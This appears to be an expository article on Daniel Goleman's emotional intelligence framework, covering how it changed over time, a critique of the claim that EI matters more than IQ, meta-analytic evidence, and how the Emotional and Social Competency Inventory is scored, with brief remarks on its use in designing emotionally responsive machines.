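# Goleman's emotional intelligence framework and its use in designing emotionally responsive machines

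## What Goleman's model contains and where it came from

Emotional intelligence (EI) is skill in perceiving, understanding and managing one's own and other people's emotions. Psychologists disagree about what else the term should include. Most people know the idea through Daniel Goleman, a Harvard-trained psychologist who reported on science for the *New York Times* and whose 1995 book *Emotional Intelligence* became an international bestseller. In *Emotional Intelligence: Issues in Paradigm Building* (2001), Goleman reported that more than five million copies were in print. People often call emotional intelligence "EQ", for "emotional quotient", by analogy with IQ. Grewal and Salovey noted in *Feeling Smart* (2005) that Americans could by then hire a coach to raise their own EQ or their child's.

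Goleman wrote first about children and schools and later for managers. His lists of named skills resemble specifications, and some engineers who build chatbots and other emotionally responsive machines have used them that way. He has revised the lists several times, so it matters which version an engineer used.

### Before 1995

The phrase "emotional intelligence" is older than Goleman's book. Michael Beldoch used it in a 1964 paper and B. Leuner in one from 1966. Keith Beasley used the term "EQ" in British Mensa's magazine in 1987, and the psychologist Reuven Bar-On used it in his doctoral dissertation the next year.

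The idea goes back further, to 1920, when the psychologist E. L. Thorndike described social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations". He doubted that laboratory tests could measure it. Later psychologists tried, with tests such as matching faces to the names of emotions, but mostly failed. In 1960 Lee Cronbach, an authority on psychological testing, concluded that fifty years of work had left social intelligence undefined and unmeasured, and most researchers accepted this.

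Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, reopened the subject in 1983 with his theory of multiple intelligences, two of which concern people. Intrapersonal intelligence is the ability to access one's own feelings, tell them apart and use them to guide behaviour. Interpersonal intelligence is the ability to read other people's moods and temperaments and so predict what they will do.

Peter Salovey of Yale and John Mayer of the University of New Hampshire then gave EI its scientific form. Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional Intelligence*, defined it as the ability to keep track of feelings, one's own and other people's, to tell them apart, and to let that knowledge guide what one thinks and does. This is narrower than Gardner's pair, since it leaves out a person's general sense of self and general judgements of others. They divided it into three mental processes:

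- appraising and expressing emotion, in oneself and in others;
- regulating emotion, in oneself and in others;
- using emotion to solve problems.

The third process had four parts: flexible planning, creative thinking, redirected attention and motivation. Their example of motivation is a student who turns anxiety about a test into more thorough preparation.

Salovey and Mayer made two concessions in their 1990 paper that matter for later work. They thought the framework could be useful even if its component skills turned out to be independent of one another. They also allowed that a person could use these skills to manipulate people. In the paper's only sentence about machines, they noted that artificial intelligence researchers had been considering adding emotion to computers as a way to prioritise and direct their processing. Using emotion as an internal control signal is very different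 from building a program that comforts its user.

### The five domains of 1995

In an interview for Big Think's *Emotional intelligence*, Goleman recalled that he had spent years covering research on the brain and emotion and wanted a frame for it. He found one in Salovey's work. The blog survival8 (2019) reproduces the passage of the 1995 book in which Goleman writes that Salovey includes Gardner's personal intelligences and expands them into five main domains: knowing one's emotions, managing emotions, motivating oneself, recognizing emotions in others, and handling relationships.

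Goleman's five domains come from the 1990 paper. Appraisal and regulation of emotion each apply to oneself and to others, which makes four domains, and the use of emotion makes the fifth. Goleman put more emphasis on motivation, which had been one of four uses of emotion. He named a whole domain after it and added hope, persistence and the willingness to delay gratification. Researchers who work in Salovey and Mayer's tradition have objected to this ever since. Brackett and colleagues (2016) count hope and delayed gratification among the qualities that fall outside emotional intelligence strictly defined.

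### The competencies

The second source of the model was business psychology. As a graduate student, Goleman had worked with David McClelland, a Harvard psychologist who argued in 1973 that employers should stop relying on academic aptitude tests and study what their best employees do. In *Working with Emotional Intelligence*, Goleman (1998) describes McClelland's study of young American diplomats. Those who scored higher on the State Department's selection exam tended to get lower job ratings later. Among other differences, the best diplomats did much better on a test in which they watched clips of people talking about emotional situations, with the sound filtered so that only the tone of voice came through, and had to tell what the speakers felt.

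McClelland used the word "competence" for a trait or habit that leads to better performance in a particular job. Goleman defined an emotional competence as a "learned capability" that grows out of emotional intelligence and leads to outstanding performance in a job. He collected 25 of them, largely from studies that companies had commissioned of their own star employees, and sorted them under his five domains. He thought that strength in about six, spread across all five domains, was typically enough.

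That definition makes the link between emotional competencies and outstanding performance circular, because a capability counts as an emotional competence only if it results in outstanding performance. Tests are needed to find out whether a list of competencies fixed in advance predicts anything.

The table lists every version in order. Its columns use the later domain names, with a separate column for motivation to show what happened to it.

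| Version | Self-awareness | Self-management | Motivation | Social awareness | Relationship management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: five domains | Knowing one's emotions | Managing emotions | Motivating oneself | Recognizing emotions in others | Handling relationships |
| 1998: 25 competencies in five domains | Emotional awareness, accurate self-assessment, self-confidence | ("Self-regulation") Self-control, trustworthiness, conscientiousness, adaptability, innovation | Achievement drive, commitment, initiative, optimism | ("Empathy") Understanding others, developing others, service orientation, leveraging diversity, political awareness | ("Social skills") Influence, communication, conflict management, leadership, change catalyst, building bonds, collaboration and cooperation, team capabilities |
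| 2001: 20 competencies in four domains | Emotional self-awareness, accurate self-assessment, self-confidence | Self-control, trustworthiness, conscientiousness, adaptability, achievement drive, initiative | No separate domain | Empathy, service orientation, organizational awareness | Developing others, influence, communication, conflict management, visionary leadership, change catalyst, building bonds, teamwork and collaboration |
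| About 2002: 18 competencies | As in 2001 | Self-control, transparency, adaptability, achievement, initiative, optimism | No separate domain | As in 2001 | Developing others, influence, conflict management, inspirational leadership, change catalyst, teamwork and collaboration |
| 2006: social intelligence, in two halves | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Primal empathy, attunement, empathic accuracy, social cognition | ("Social facility") Synchrony, self-presentation, influence, concern |
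| 2017: 12 competencies | Emotional self-awareness | Self-control, adaptability, achievement orientation, positive outlook | No separate domain | Empathy, organizational awareness | Influence, coach and mentor, conflict management, teamwork, inspirational leadership |

In *An EI-Based Theory of Performance* (2001), Goleman explains the drop from 25 competencies to 20 by five mergers. Innovation was merged into initiative, optimism into achievement drive, and commitment into leadership. Understanding others and leveraging diversity were combined as empathy, and the two teamwork competencies became one. Comparing the lists shows that developing others also moved from the empathy group to relationship management, which his account of the mergers omits. The list of 18 dropped conscientiousness, communication and building bonds, renamed trustworthiness "transparency", and restored optimism as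 a separate competency. The list of 12 dropped six more, including self-confidence, initiative and transparency.

Later versions of the model dropped motivation as a separate component but kept parts of it. *What Makes a Leader?*, Goleman's widely read 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article, still listed motivation as one of five components and defined it as a passion for work that goes beyond money or status. Three years later, two of motivation's four competencies, achievement drive and initiative, were under self-management. Optimism had become part of achievement drive, and commitment had moved to the social side. The list of 12 competencies retains achievement orientation and a positive outlook.

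Goleman's definition also changed. Texas A&M University's *What is Emotional Intelligence?* quotes an earlier version that includes recognizing feelings, "motivating ourselves", and managing emotions. By 2001, his general definition covered only recognizing and regulating emotions in ourselves and in others. A five-element list that includes motivation therefore reflects his 1990s model.

The 2006 book, *Social Intelligence*, stands a little apart. Goleman had until then treated social intelligence as part of EI, and he came to think that this drew attention away from what happens between people while they interact. He divided the subject into social awareness, which is what we sense about others, and social facility, which is what we then do. Social awareness has four components:

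- primal empathy: picking up nonverbal signs of emotion and feeling with the other person;
- attunement: listening with full attention;
- empathic accuracy: understanding what another person thinks, feels and intends;
- social cognition: knowing how the social world works.

Social facility has four more:

- synchrony: interacting smoothly at the nonverbal level;
- self-presentation: presenting oneself effectively;
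- influence: shaping how an interaction turns out;
- concern: caring about what others need and acting on it.

Concern is the odd one out. The other seven are things that a skilled swindler could do well.

### Two questions, four domains

Goleman presents the four-domain version as a two-by-two grid. One axis separates one's own emotions from other people's, and the other separates recognizing emotions from regulating them. Recognizing one's own emotions is self-awareness, and regulating them is self-management. Recognizing other people's emotions is social awareness, and regulating them is relationship management. Goleman holds that all the main theories of EI share this core, whatever terms they use.

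A workplace quarrel involves all four. Suppose Ruth and Owen run a client presentation together and it goes badly. At the review meeting, Owen says in front of the head of department that it failed because Ruth's figures came in late.

Ruth's face goes hot and she wants to interrupt. In Goleman's 1995 account of the brain, the urge comes so fast because a small part of the incoming signal goes straight to the amygdala, a brain region central to emotion, and can set off a reaction before the cortex has fully understood what is happening. Self-awareness means noticing the reaction and naming it correctly. The EI Consortium's *Emotional Competence Framework* (1998), which sets out the behaviour behind each of the 25 competencies, describes people with emotional awareness as knowing which emotions they feel and why. Ruth realises that she is angry, and angrier than she might be because the accusation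 is half true.

Self-management does not require Ruth to stop feeling angry. In Goleman's account, people with good self-regulation have the same bad moods and impulses as everyone else, but they find ways to control or redirect them. Ruth waits a few seconds, then says in an ordinary voice that the figures were two days late and that this was her fault. The Consortium's list also includes admitting one's mistakes, under trustworthiness.

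Ruth notices that Owen is talking quickly and keeps glancing at the head of department, and she concludes that he is frightened of taking the blame. In Goleman's model, reading someone's feelings from tone and expression is empathy. Ruth also remembers that the head is about to decide who leads the next project, which explains why Owen chose this meeting to speak up. Goleman classes this understanding of power and politics in a group as organizational awareness.

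Ruth uses all this in relationship management, specifically conflict management, which means bringing the disagreement into the open and helping to calm it. She proposes that she and Owen go through the whole timeline that afternoon, including the late figures. Afterwards she tells him in private that it was unfair to accuse her in front of their boss.

Each step depends on the one before. If Ruth had not noticed her anger, she would have had little chance of holding it back, and if she had been shouting, she would probably not have noticed Owen's glances. Goleman, Richard Boyatzis of Case Western Reserve University and the consultant Ruth Jacobs reported this pattern in workplace data. Self-awareness was a prerequisite for self-management, which predicted social skill, and a secondary path ran from self-awareness through empathy to social skill.

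The evidence only partly supports this grid. Boyatzis, Goleman and Kenneth Rhee gave a questionnaire on the 20 competencies to nearly six hundred managers, professionals and graduate students, and the answers fell into three clusters, with social awareness merged into relationship management. Goleman conceded that the distinction between those two domains may be "more theoretical than empirical", perhaps because colleagues who rate a manager can see how she treats people but can only infer how well she reads them. The distinction may matter more for a machine, since recognizing an emotion and choosing a reply can be engineered separately.

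### Why Goleman calls competencies learned, and what he says EI is not

Goleman treats EI as a potential and a competency as a skill that someone develops from it through practice. He compares people who haven't developed that potential to a student with excellent spatial ability who never learns geometry, or a person with perfect pitch who never takes singing lessons. Similarly, a very empathic person may be poor at handling customers because nobody has taught them how. Introducing the list of 12 competencies in the *Harvard Business Review*, Goleman still calls them "learned and learnable".

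He also holds that the potential itself can grow. IQ changes little after the teens, he writes, while studies that follow people over the years find that they get better at handling their emotions and impulses, which he calls by the old-fashioned word "maturity". This argument is weaker than it looks, because people may mellow with age without any training. Goleman himself is scathing about leadership courses. The most systematic study of returns on leadership training that he knew of found that a well-regarded week-long seminar for top executives had slightly worsened their job performance. He attributes this to the emotional circuits of the brain learning differently from the parts that handle abstract reasoning, so that classroom teaching about empathy does little to increase it. On this view, the competencies can be learned, but most companies teach them the wrong way.

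Goleman has spent some effort on saying what EI is not:

- It is not merely "being nice". Sometimes it means confronting a person with a truth that he or she has been avoiding.
- Nor is it giving free rein to feelings. The point is to express them appropriately and effectively.
- It is not a female speciality. In the data he cites, women are on average more empathic and more aware of their emotions, men are more self-confident and handle stress better, and the totals come out even.
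- Empathy is not an attempt to please everybody, which for a leader "would make action impossible". It means considering people's feelings along with other factors when making a decision.

In describing Goleman and Boyatzis's model, Key Step Media adds that people commonly mistake EI for empathy alone. The first and last points on the list matter when a company calls its software emotionally intelligent because it is warm and agreeable. By Goleman's standard, warmth and agreeableness are not enough, and in some conversations they would be a failing.

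Goleman himself contrasted people with machines. He described a flight attendant whose passengers had stood up before the plane reached the gate. She sang "You're staaan-ding!" over the intercom in the voice one uses for a naughty small child, and everyone laughed and sat down. Goleman wrote in 1998 that a computer voice could have recited the federal regulation just as accurately but would never have shifted the mood as she did. Computers could not hit the right emotional note, he wrote, "at least not yet".

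### Ability, mixed and trait views

Psychologists now sort theories of EI into three groups, and much of the argument about Goleman is over which of them should be called emotional intelligence.

On the **ability** view, EI is a mental ability like verbal or spatial reasoning. Salovey and Mayer moved further toward this view after 1990, and their 1997 model has four levels: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them (knowing, for example, that anger often gives way to shame), and managing them. *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) still describes EI as a mental ability. If it is, some answers to emotional problems are better than others, and people can be tested on whether they give the better ones.

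A mixed model adds motivation, personality and social skills to emotional ability. Mayer, Salovey and their colleague David Caruso called Goleman's model mixed after reading his 1995 book, and he objected. In 2001 he answered that the book explored a new idea and did not set out a systematic model, and that his 1998 theory listed separate abilities that combine thought and feeling and are distinct from IQ. He agreed that a warm, outgoing nature is not a competency, but argued that optimism might look like a personality trait and still refer to specific behaviour.

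The reply works well enough for conflict management but badly for conscientiousness, which is also the name of one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality. To show that this competency matters at work, Goleman cites a 1991 review by Murray Barrick and Michael Mount, which covered research on the personality trait. He cannot use that evidence and also keep personality out of the model. The label is still used. *Emotional Intelligence*, in the psychology textbook Noba, describes his model as a blend of emotional skills, cognitive intelligence and personality traits.

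The **trait** view, developed by the psychologist K. V. Petrides, treats EI as part of personality rather than as a form of intelligence. Petrides defines trait EI as people's perceptions of their own emotional tendencies. People high in trait EI believe they are good with emotions, but trait EI tests do not try to determine whether they are right.

The three views also differ on manipulation. Salovey and Mayer could call a con artist emotionally intelligent. Goleman, in describing the influence competency, requires people to be genuine and to put collective goals ahead of their own interests, because otherwise persuasion becomes manipulation. This is a value judgement in what he presents as a list of skills, and engineers who borrow "influence" from the list can easily omit the requirement.

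### Terms for testing people and machines

Each view suits a different kind of test. A **questionnaire** asks people about themselves. Ruth might rate how well "I stay calm under pressure" describes her. A **performance test** gives her problems to solve, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face, and scores her answers. Emotional problems rarely have a provable solution, so scorers may use consensus scoring, which counts as correct whatever most people, or most experts, choose. In a **360-degree rating**, Ruth's boss, peers and subordinates answer questions about her behaviour, and she usually answers them too. Goleman and Boyatzis designed their competency inventories as 360-degree ratings.

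A **correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and +1 means a perfect match. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. Mayer, for example, found a correlation of .36 between his own EI test and verbal IQ. Squaring .36 gives about .13, so the two tests share roughly 13 percent of their variation and largely measure different things.

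A test has **construct validity** to the degree that it measures what it claims to measure. A supposed empathy test that really measures vocabulary has little construct validity. A test has **incremental validity** if it predicts something, such as job performance, beyond what IQ and personality tests already predict.

**Affective computing** is computing that senses, responds to, arises from or influences emotion. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) coined the name. A **language model** is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Validity applies to benchmarks as it does to tests for people, and a benchmark with "emotional intelligence" in its title may not measure emotional intelligence.

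## The claim that emotional intelligence matters more than IQ

Goleman attached a claim about value to his list of skills. The subtitle of the 1995 book is *Why It Can Matter More Than IQ*, and over the next three years he put numbers to it. Managers and consultants repeated the claim, and so did engineers in Rosalind Picard's group at MIT. The main numbers are shares of quite different things, so they can't be compared directly:

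| Where | Claim | What the number is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| *Emotional Intelligence* (1995) | IQ contributes at best about 20 percent to the factors that determine success in life | Differences in success between people |
| Goleman, *Working with Emotional Intelligence* (1998) | IQ accounts for at most 25 percent of job success, and perhaps only 4 to 10 percent | Differences in job performance between people |
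| The same book | Among a group of scientists, EI mattered about four times as much as IQ | Unclear |
| The same book | Two thirds of the abilities essential for effective performance are emotional competencies | Items on companies' lists |
| Goleman, *What Makes a Leader?* (1998) | EI is twice as important as technical skills and IQ, in jobs at all levels | Items on companies' lists |
| The same article | EI accounts for nearly 90 percent of the difference between star and average senior leaders | Differences between leaders' profiles, drawn from the same lists |

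### Where the 20 percent came from

Goleman repeated the 1995 figure in ASCD's *On Emotional Intelligence* (1996), an interview for an education magazine. When asked whether EI was just as important as IQ, he answered that IQ contributes at best about 20 percent and that this "leaves 80 percent to everything else".

Goleman's figure probably came from Howard Gardner's review of *The Bell Curve* (1994) in The American Prospect. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray had argued in the book that measured intelligence increasingly determines who succeeds and who fails in American society. Gardner replied that nearly all the correlations between intelligence and social outcomes "explain at most 20 percent of the variance". He then restated this as over 80 percent of the "factors" lying beyond measured intelligence, which is very close to Goleman's wording. But Gardner was arguing that IQ is not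 destiny, and his examples of other influences were social class and luck.

"Variance" measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose a researcher gives a thousand adults an IQ test, scores their success by income and occupation, and finds a correlation of .45 between the two. Squaring .45 gives .2025, so IQ accounts for about 20 percent of the variance in success. If she predicts each person's success from IQ, her squared errors will be on average about 20 percent smaller than if she had guessed the average for everyone. This result does not mean that a fifth of any one person's success came from IQ.

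The other 80 percent is the variance in success that IQ does not predict. It reflects parents' money, schooling, health, the state of the economy when a person started work, luck, errors in both measurements, and whatever emotional skill contributes. To account for all of it, an EI test would have to be unrelated to IQ and correlate with success at .89, the square root of .80. No psychological test predicts careers nearly that well. A more realistic correlation of .20 would account for 4 percent of the variance and leave 76 percent unexplained.

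Twenty percent is also a bigger effect than it sounds. If both measures follow a bell curve and correlate at .45, about 65 percent of people in the top half for IQ end up in the top half for success, compared with about 35 percent of people in the bottom half for IQ.

### People already selected for IQ

Goleman made a better argument in 1998. Professional and technical fields typically require an IQ of 110 to 120. Everyone in these fields meets that requirement, so IQ gives few of them an advantage over their colleagues, while their emotional skills still vary widely. This is an effect of **range restriction**, in which a correlation shrinks because the people in a sample differ little on one of the two measures. Height matters enormously in basketball, for example, but it is a much weaker guide to who is best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall.

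A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that among all adults, IQ correlates with career success at .45, an EI test correlates with it at .20, and IQ and EI are unrelated. IQ then accounts for 20 percent of the variance in success and EI for 4 percent. Among people with an IQ above 120, about one adult in eleven, the standard deviation of IQ is only about 6 points, compared with 15 in the population. Within this group the correlation between IQ and success drops to about .20, so IQ accounts for only 4 percent of the variance. EI accounts for nearly 5 percent, because success itself varies less. EI now accounts for more of the variance than IQ, although neither has become more or less useful to any individual.

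So Goleman's claim can be true of surgeons but false of people in general. It would also mislead an employer who stopped considering IQ because of it, since new recruits would then vary more in IQ and those differences would start to matter again.

Some of Goleman's most striking evidence has the same explanation. He cites a study of Harvard graduates in law, medicine, teaching and business that found a zero or negative correlation between their entrance exam scores and their later success. Harvard had already chosen these people partly for their scores. The diplomats in McClelland's study had also all passed the State Department's exam.

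Range restriction also helps explain why estimates of IQ's share run from 4 to 25 percent. *EI Issues and Common Misunderstandings* traces Goleman's top figure to reviews by Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Ronda Hunter from the early 1980s. Hunter and Hunter had adjusted their correlations upward to estimate what they would be without prior selection. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that reviews of this kind had adjusted too much, and put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at .31, or about 10 percent of the variance. That matches the middle of Goleman's three figures, so his scepticism about the highest one now seems fairly well founded.

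Goleman's argument depends on employers selecting heavily for IQ and hardly at all for EI, but one of his own stories suggests otherwise. Penn, a brilliant and arrogant Yale student, got interviews everywhere but only one job offer. Matt, who was less brilliant academically but well liked, got seven offers from eight interviews. Those employers were screening for emotional skill. If most employers do, then professionals differ less in EI than Goleman supposes, and EI's advantage over IQ is smaller.

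### "Four times more important"

In *Working with Emotional Intelligence*, Goleman reported that emotional intelligence abilities were about four times more important than IQ for professional success and prestige. The figure rests on one unpublished study. Beginning in the 1950s, researchers at Berkeley gave IQ and personality tests to eighty doctoral students in science, and psychologists interviewed them and rated qualities such as emotional balance, integrity and effectiveness with people. In 1994, when the former students were in their early seventies, researchers estimated how successful each had been from résumés, the opinions of experts in their fields, and reference works.

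The Norwegian psychologist Hallvard Føllesdal raised two objections in *Daniel Goleman ble ikke feilsitert* ("Daniel Goleman was not misquoted") (2016). First, nobody had formulated a theory of EI or built a test for it in the 1950s, so the researchers were measuring personality and interviewers' impressions. Second, the Berkeley doctoral students had probably been admitted on criteria that demand high intelligence, so one would expect a weak result for IQ from range restriction alone. A ratio of four is easy to get in such a group. If IQ correlated with success at .10 and the psychologists' ratings at .20, IQ would account for 1 percent of the variance and the ratings for 4 percent.

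### Counting competencies

The remaining numbers come from **competency models**, which are companies' lists of the abilities their best employees have. For *What Makes a Leader?*, Goleman analysed models from 188 companies, most of them large and global. To build some of the models, psychologists asked senior managers which capabilities typified their most outstanding leaders. For others, they picked out star performers by an objective measure, such as a division's profits, then interviewed and tested them alongside average performers. Each list had seven to fifteen items, which Goleman sorted into technical skills, cognitive abilities and emotional competencies. He calculated the ratio of the three and concluded that emotional intelligence was "twice as important" as the others.

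A ratio of this kind depends on how finely someone divides the list of abilities. Suppose a company lists twelve abilities and counts eight as emotional, including teamwork, influence, conflict management and leading change. The ratio is two to one. If the company's psychologist had combined those four into a single item, "handles people well", the ratio would be five to four, even though the leaders' behavior would be the same. The emotional category is also broad. It included "effectiveness in leading change", which surely requires some thinking, while long-term vision was classed as a cognitive skill.

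The lists also leave out abilities that every senior manager needs and has, such as reading a balance sheet, because a model built by comparing stars with average performers includes only the abilities on which the two groups differ. The figure of nearly 90 percent therefore describes differences among people who are already senior leaders, and it is weak evidence of what got them the job. Goleman, Boyatzis and Annie McKee later repeated the analysis with close to 500 models in *Primal Leadership* and arrived at about 85 percent. As quoted in Leading Sapiens' *EQ vs IQ* (2022), a leadership coach's blog, they mention the narrow range of IQ among executives as one reason for the result.

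Goleman's strongest business evidence comes from earnings data. In a 1996 study of a global food and beverage company, McClelland found that divisions beat their yearly earnings goals by 20 percent when their senior managers had a "critical mass" of EI capabilities. Divisions whose leaders lacked it fell short by almost as much. However, the study covered only one company, and a division's success may also make its managers look more capable.

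### Goleman's reply

Goleman has since said that people misread him. In his introduction to the tenth-anniversary edition of the 1995 book, which Leading Sapiens quotes, he called the claim that EQ accounts for 80 percent of success "preposterous". In TIME's *They've Taken Emotional Intelligence Too Far*, he wrote that people who repeat it are "dead wrong". He traced the misreading to the magazine's own 1995 cover about EQ. Grewal and Salovey reproduced that cover in American Scientist, and its text suggested that emotional intelligence "may be the best predictor of success in life". Goleman now stressed that IQ is by far the better predictor of which jobs a person can hold, but that EI matters more among people who are all clever.

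Goleman is right that he attributed the 80 percent to "everything else", never to EI alone. But the interviewer in 1996 had asked him to compare EI with IQ, so answering with 20 and 80 percent was bound to mislead people.

Goleman's reply doesn't hold up on the broader claim. In 1998 he promised to show that EI counts more than IQ or expertise in deciding who excels at "any job", emphasizing "any". In *What Makes a Leader?* he extended the two-to-one ratio to jobs at all levels. By 2005 he was writing that IQ and technical expertise are much stronger predictors of excellence in lower-rung jobs. This was a sensible change of mind, but he presented it as other people's misunderstanding. The 1998 book did, however, also include the narrower argument about people already selected for IQ.

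When Føllesdal mentioned the "four times" passage in the journal of the Norwegian Psychological Association, Goleman answered that he had never said such a thing and did not believe it was true (Helmikstøl, 2016, *Jeg er feilsitert* ["I have been misquoted"]). Føllesdal then printed the paragraph. Goleman replied that Føllesdal was right, that he had forgotten the passage, and that he would try to make it clearer in future printings (Helmikstøl, 2016, *Et emosjonelt intelligent svar* ["An emotionally intelligent answer"]). Føllesdal was delighted and suggested that this was perhaps an emotionally intelligent answer.

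### What the meta-analyses found

The most direct way to check the claim is to compare employees' scores on EI tests with their job performance. Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman's influential 2010 meta-analysis, *Emotional Intelligence: An Integrative Meta-Analysis and Cascading Model*, pooled many such studies and sorted them by type of test. Ability tests correlated with job performance at .18, which is about 3 percent of the variance. Self-rated questionnaires built on mixed models correlated at .47, or 22 percent, which would put them level with the higher estimates for IQ.

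People who scored higher on the ability tests outperformed lower scorers in jobs with a lot of **emotional labour**, where workers must show particular feelings as part of the work, but did worse than them in jobs with little of it. This fits badly with the idea that EI determines who excels at any job.

Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 43 samples with nearly 5,800 people in *The Relation Between Emotional Intelligence and Job Performance* (2011). Emotional intelligence correlated with job performance at .24 to .30, depending on the type of test, and so accounted for 6 to 9 percent of the variance in performance. EI questionnaires also improved predictions based on IQ and the five broad personality traits, and for a few years this was the best evidence that Goleman's kind of EI adds something new.

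Oddly, however, people's descriptions of themselves predict their job performance better than tests of what they can do. Joseph, Newman, O'Boyle and Jing Jin investigated why in *Why Does Self-Reported Emotional Intelligence Predict Job Performance?* (2015). They found that mixed questionnaires correlated with supervisors' ratings at .29, lower than the earlier estimate. Seven other measures together accounted for about 62 percent of the variance in mixed EI scores: conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability, cognitive ability, ability EI, general confidence in getting things done, and people's ratings of their own job performance. With all seven held constant, the coefficient linking mixed EI to performance was −.02, effectively zero.

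So the questionnaires do predict performance, but only by combining things that psychologists could already measure. One of these is nearly circular, since people who think they are good at their jobs tend to be somewhat better at them. An employer who can use only one short questionnaire may not care, and the psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, whom Leading Sapiens also quotes, has joked that even if EQ is "old wine in a new bottle", the wine is drinkable. But these results don't support the idea of a separate quality that matters more than IQ. In *Psykologtidsskriftet*, Helmikstøl summarised Føllesdal's own review of the field as finding little to suggest that EI is of great importance in working life.

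Goleman and Boyatzis can still object that most of these studies used self-ratings, whereas their own inventories rely on ratings by colleagues. There is a separate dispute over whether those inventories measure a single construct.

### A skill, or a demand from employers?

Some critics think the real question is who decided what counts as good performance, not how well EI predicts it.

In *Cold Intimacies* (2007), a history of how psychologists' language entered the workplace, the sociologist Eva Illouz argued that managers came to treat emotional style as a kind of capital, and that tests of emotional intelligence let them classify and rank employees by it. The literary scholar Merve Emre made a related case in the *New Yorker* in 2021, on the twenty-fifth anniversary of Goleman's book, and defended it in conversation with the organisational psychologist Adam Grant in *Merve Emre on Emotional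 Intelligence as Corporate Control* (Grant, 2021). Sociologists, above all Arlie Hochschild, had described emotional labour as work that a company requires because it brings in money. Emre argues that renaming it "emotional intelligence", as psychologists did, made it look like an aptitude inside the worker and obscured the employer's role.

Emre also read the news reports and papers behind Goleman's examples. Many of his cases of people without EI are stories of murders and stabbings. In the sources, she found accounts of extreme poverty and of people with little access to lawyers or mental health care. In her view, Goleman had turned these accounts into parables about individuals who failed to control themselves.

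Grant agrees with part of this, and his example is one of Goleman's favourite studies. In his 1996 interview, Goleman described preschoolers who could eat one marshmallow right away or wait and get two. Years later, the ones who waited scored on average 210 points higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test, which Goleman took as evidence for the value of impulse control. Grant points out that poor children were much less likely to wait. A child who seldom gets treats, and has less reason to trust that the adult will bring a second one, may be making a reasonable choice by eating the first right away.

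In companies, Emre argues, employees who learn to control their feelings also learn to suppress their resentment of their working conditions. During the pandemic, she says, universities expected staff to teach while looking after their own children at home, and offered them mindfulness training over Zoom when they burned out. Someone applying her argument to the quarrel between Ruth and Owen would ask why the figures were late and whether the company had given two people the work of four.

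Grant argues that the skills are real whoever profits from them. People differ in how well they read and manage emotions, as Emre concedes. Airlines have good reason to want pilots who stay calm in turbulence, and schools to want teachers who notice that a pupil is giving up. Grant also values the skills away from work. He admits that he controls his frustration better with colleagues than with his children, and thinks this makes him a worse parent. He likes the word "intelligence" because it helps children who are bad at mathematics see that they have another important ability. Emre would rather go back to the term "emotional labour", or talk about relationships, since a row involves two people.

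The finding that ability EI helps mainly in jobs with high emotional labour supports both Grant and Emre, since it shows that the skill makes a difference and that it does so where employers require workers to display feelings. They agree on training. Grant says he was disturbed during the pandemic by companies that taught stress management when they could have fired abusive bosses, and he proposes that leaders should "ban psychological solutions to organizational problems". Emre fully supports this and would spend the training money on the workers.

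## The tests of Goleman's competencies and the dispute over measuring emotional intelligence

Companies that train staff in emotional skills need to know who has the skills and whether the training worked. Goleman and Boyatzis built inventories to measure this. The poor results for self-rated questionnaires don't necessarily count against these inventories, but psychologists have raised other doubts about them, most of which also apply to rival tests.

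### From interviews to a questionnaire

Boyatzis and his colleagues first identified competencies through interviews, as Boyatzis (2018) recounts in *The Behavioral Level of Emotional Intelligence and Its Measurement*. They asked bosses, peers and subordinates to nominate the outstanding people in a particular job, then compared those who appeared on several lists with a random sample of those nobody had nominated. Each person described four to six incidents at work, including some in which they had felt ineffective, while the interviewer kept asking what happened next and what they had said, thought and felt. Coders searched the recordings for behaviour that was more common in the outstanding group and sorted it into competencies.

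A person spent about fifteen minutes describing each incident, and two coders each took two to three times that long to code the recording. Five incidents therefore took at least five hours of the coders' time, before they met to settle their disagreements. Researchers couldn't collect samples large enough for statistical analysis this way, so Boyatzis turned the coded behaviour into questionnaire items.

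The result was the Emotional Competence Inventory (ECI). In *Clustering competence in emotional intelligence*, Boyatzis, Goleman and Rhee trace about 40 percent of it to a questionnaire Boyatzis wrote in 1991. Staff of the Hay Group, a management consultancy, helped rewrite it in early 1999, using the firm's data on hundreds of companies. It had 110 items covering 20 competencies. Raters chose a number from 1 (behaviour the person shows only sporadically) to 6 (behaviour the person shows in most or all situations where it is appropriate). In 2007 Boyatzis, Goleman and Hay brought out a successor, the Emotional and Social Competency Inventory (ESCI), with 68 items on the 12 competencies of the latest list.

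### How Ruth would get a score

Suppose that Ruth takes the ESCI after her quarrel with Owen. She rates herself and then chooses others to rate her. *Emotional and Social Competency Inventory FAQs* (2016), a guide for participants from Korn Ferry, the consultancy that now runs the test, advises her to pick at least seven people besides her manager. They should have known her for at least four months and dealt with her several times a month, including within the past half year. Ruth sees her manager's individual ratings, but only group averages for peers and subordinates. If a rater leaves more than a quarter of the questions blank or marked "don't know", the system discards that rater's survey. Only Ruth and an accredited coach see the results.

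The items describe behavior that other people can observe. For example, an item on conflict management might measure how often someone brings a disagreement into the open.

In *The Power of EI Competencies Over Intelligence and Individual Performance*, Truninger, Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues (2018) explain how they scored the university edition, which has five items per competency. Raters answer each item from 0 ("never shown") to 10 ("consistently shown"). The researchers average the raters' answers to each item and then average the five items. If Ruth's item averages for conflict management were 8, 7, 6, 7 and 7, her score would be 7.0. Raters tend to be generous, so 7.0 is not especially high. The 864 managers in the study, all taking a part-time MBA, averaged 7.64 across the whole inventory.

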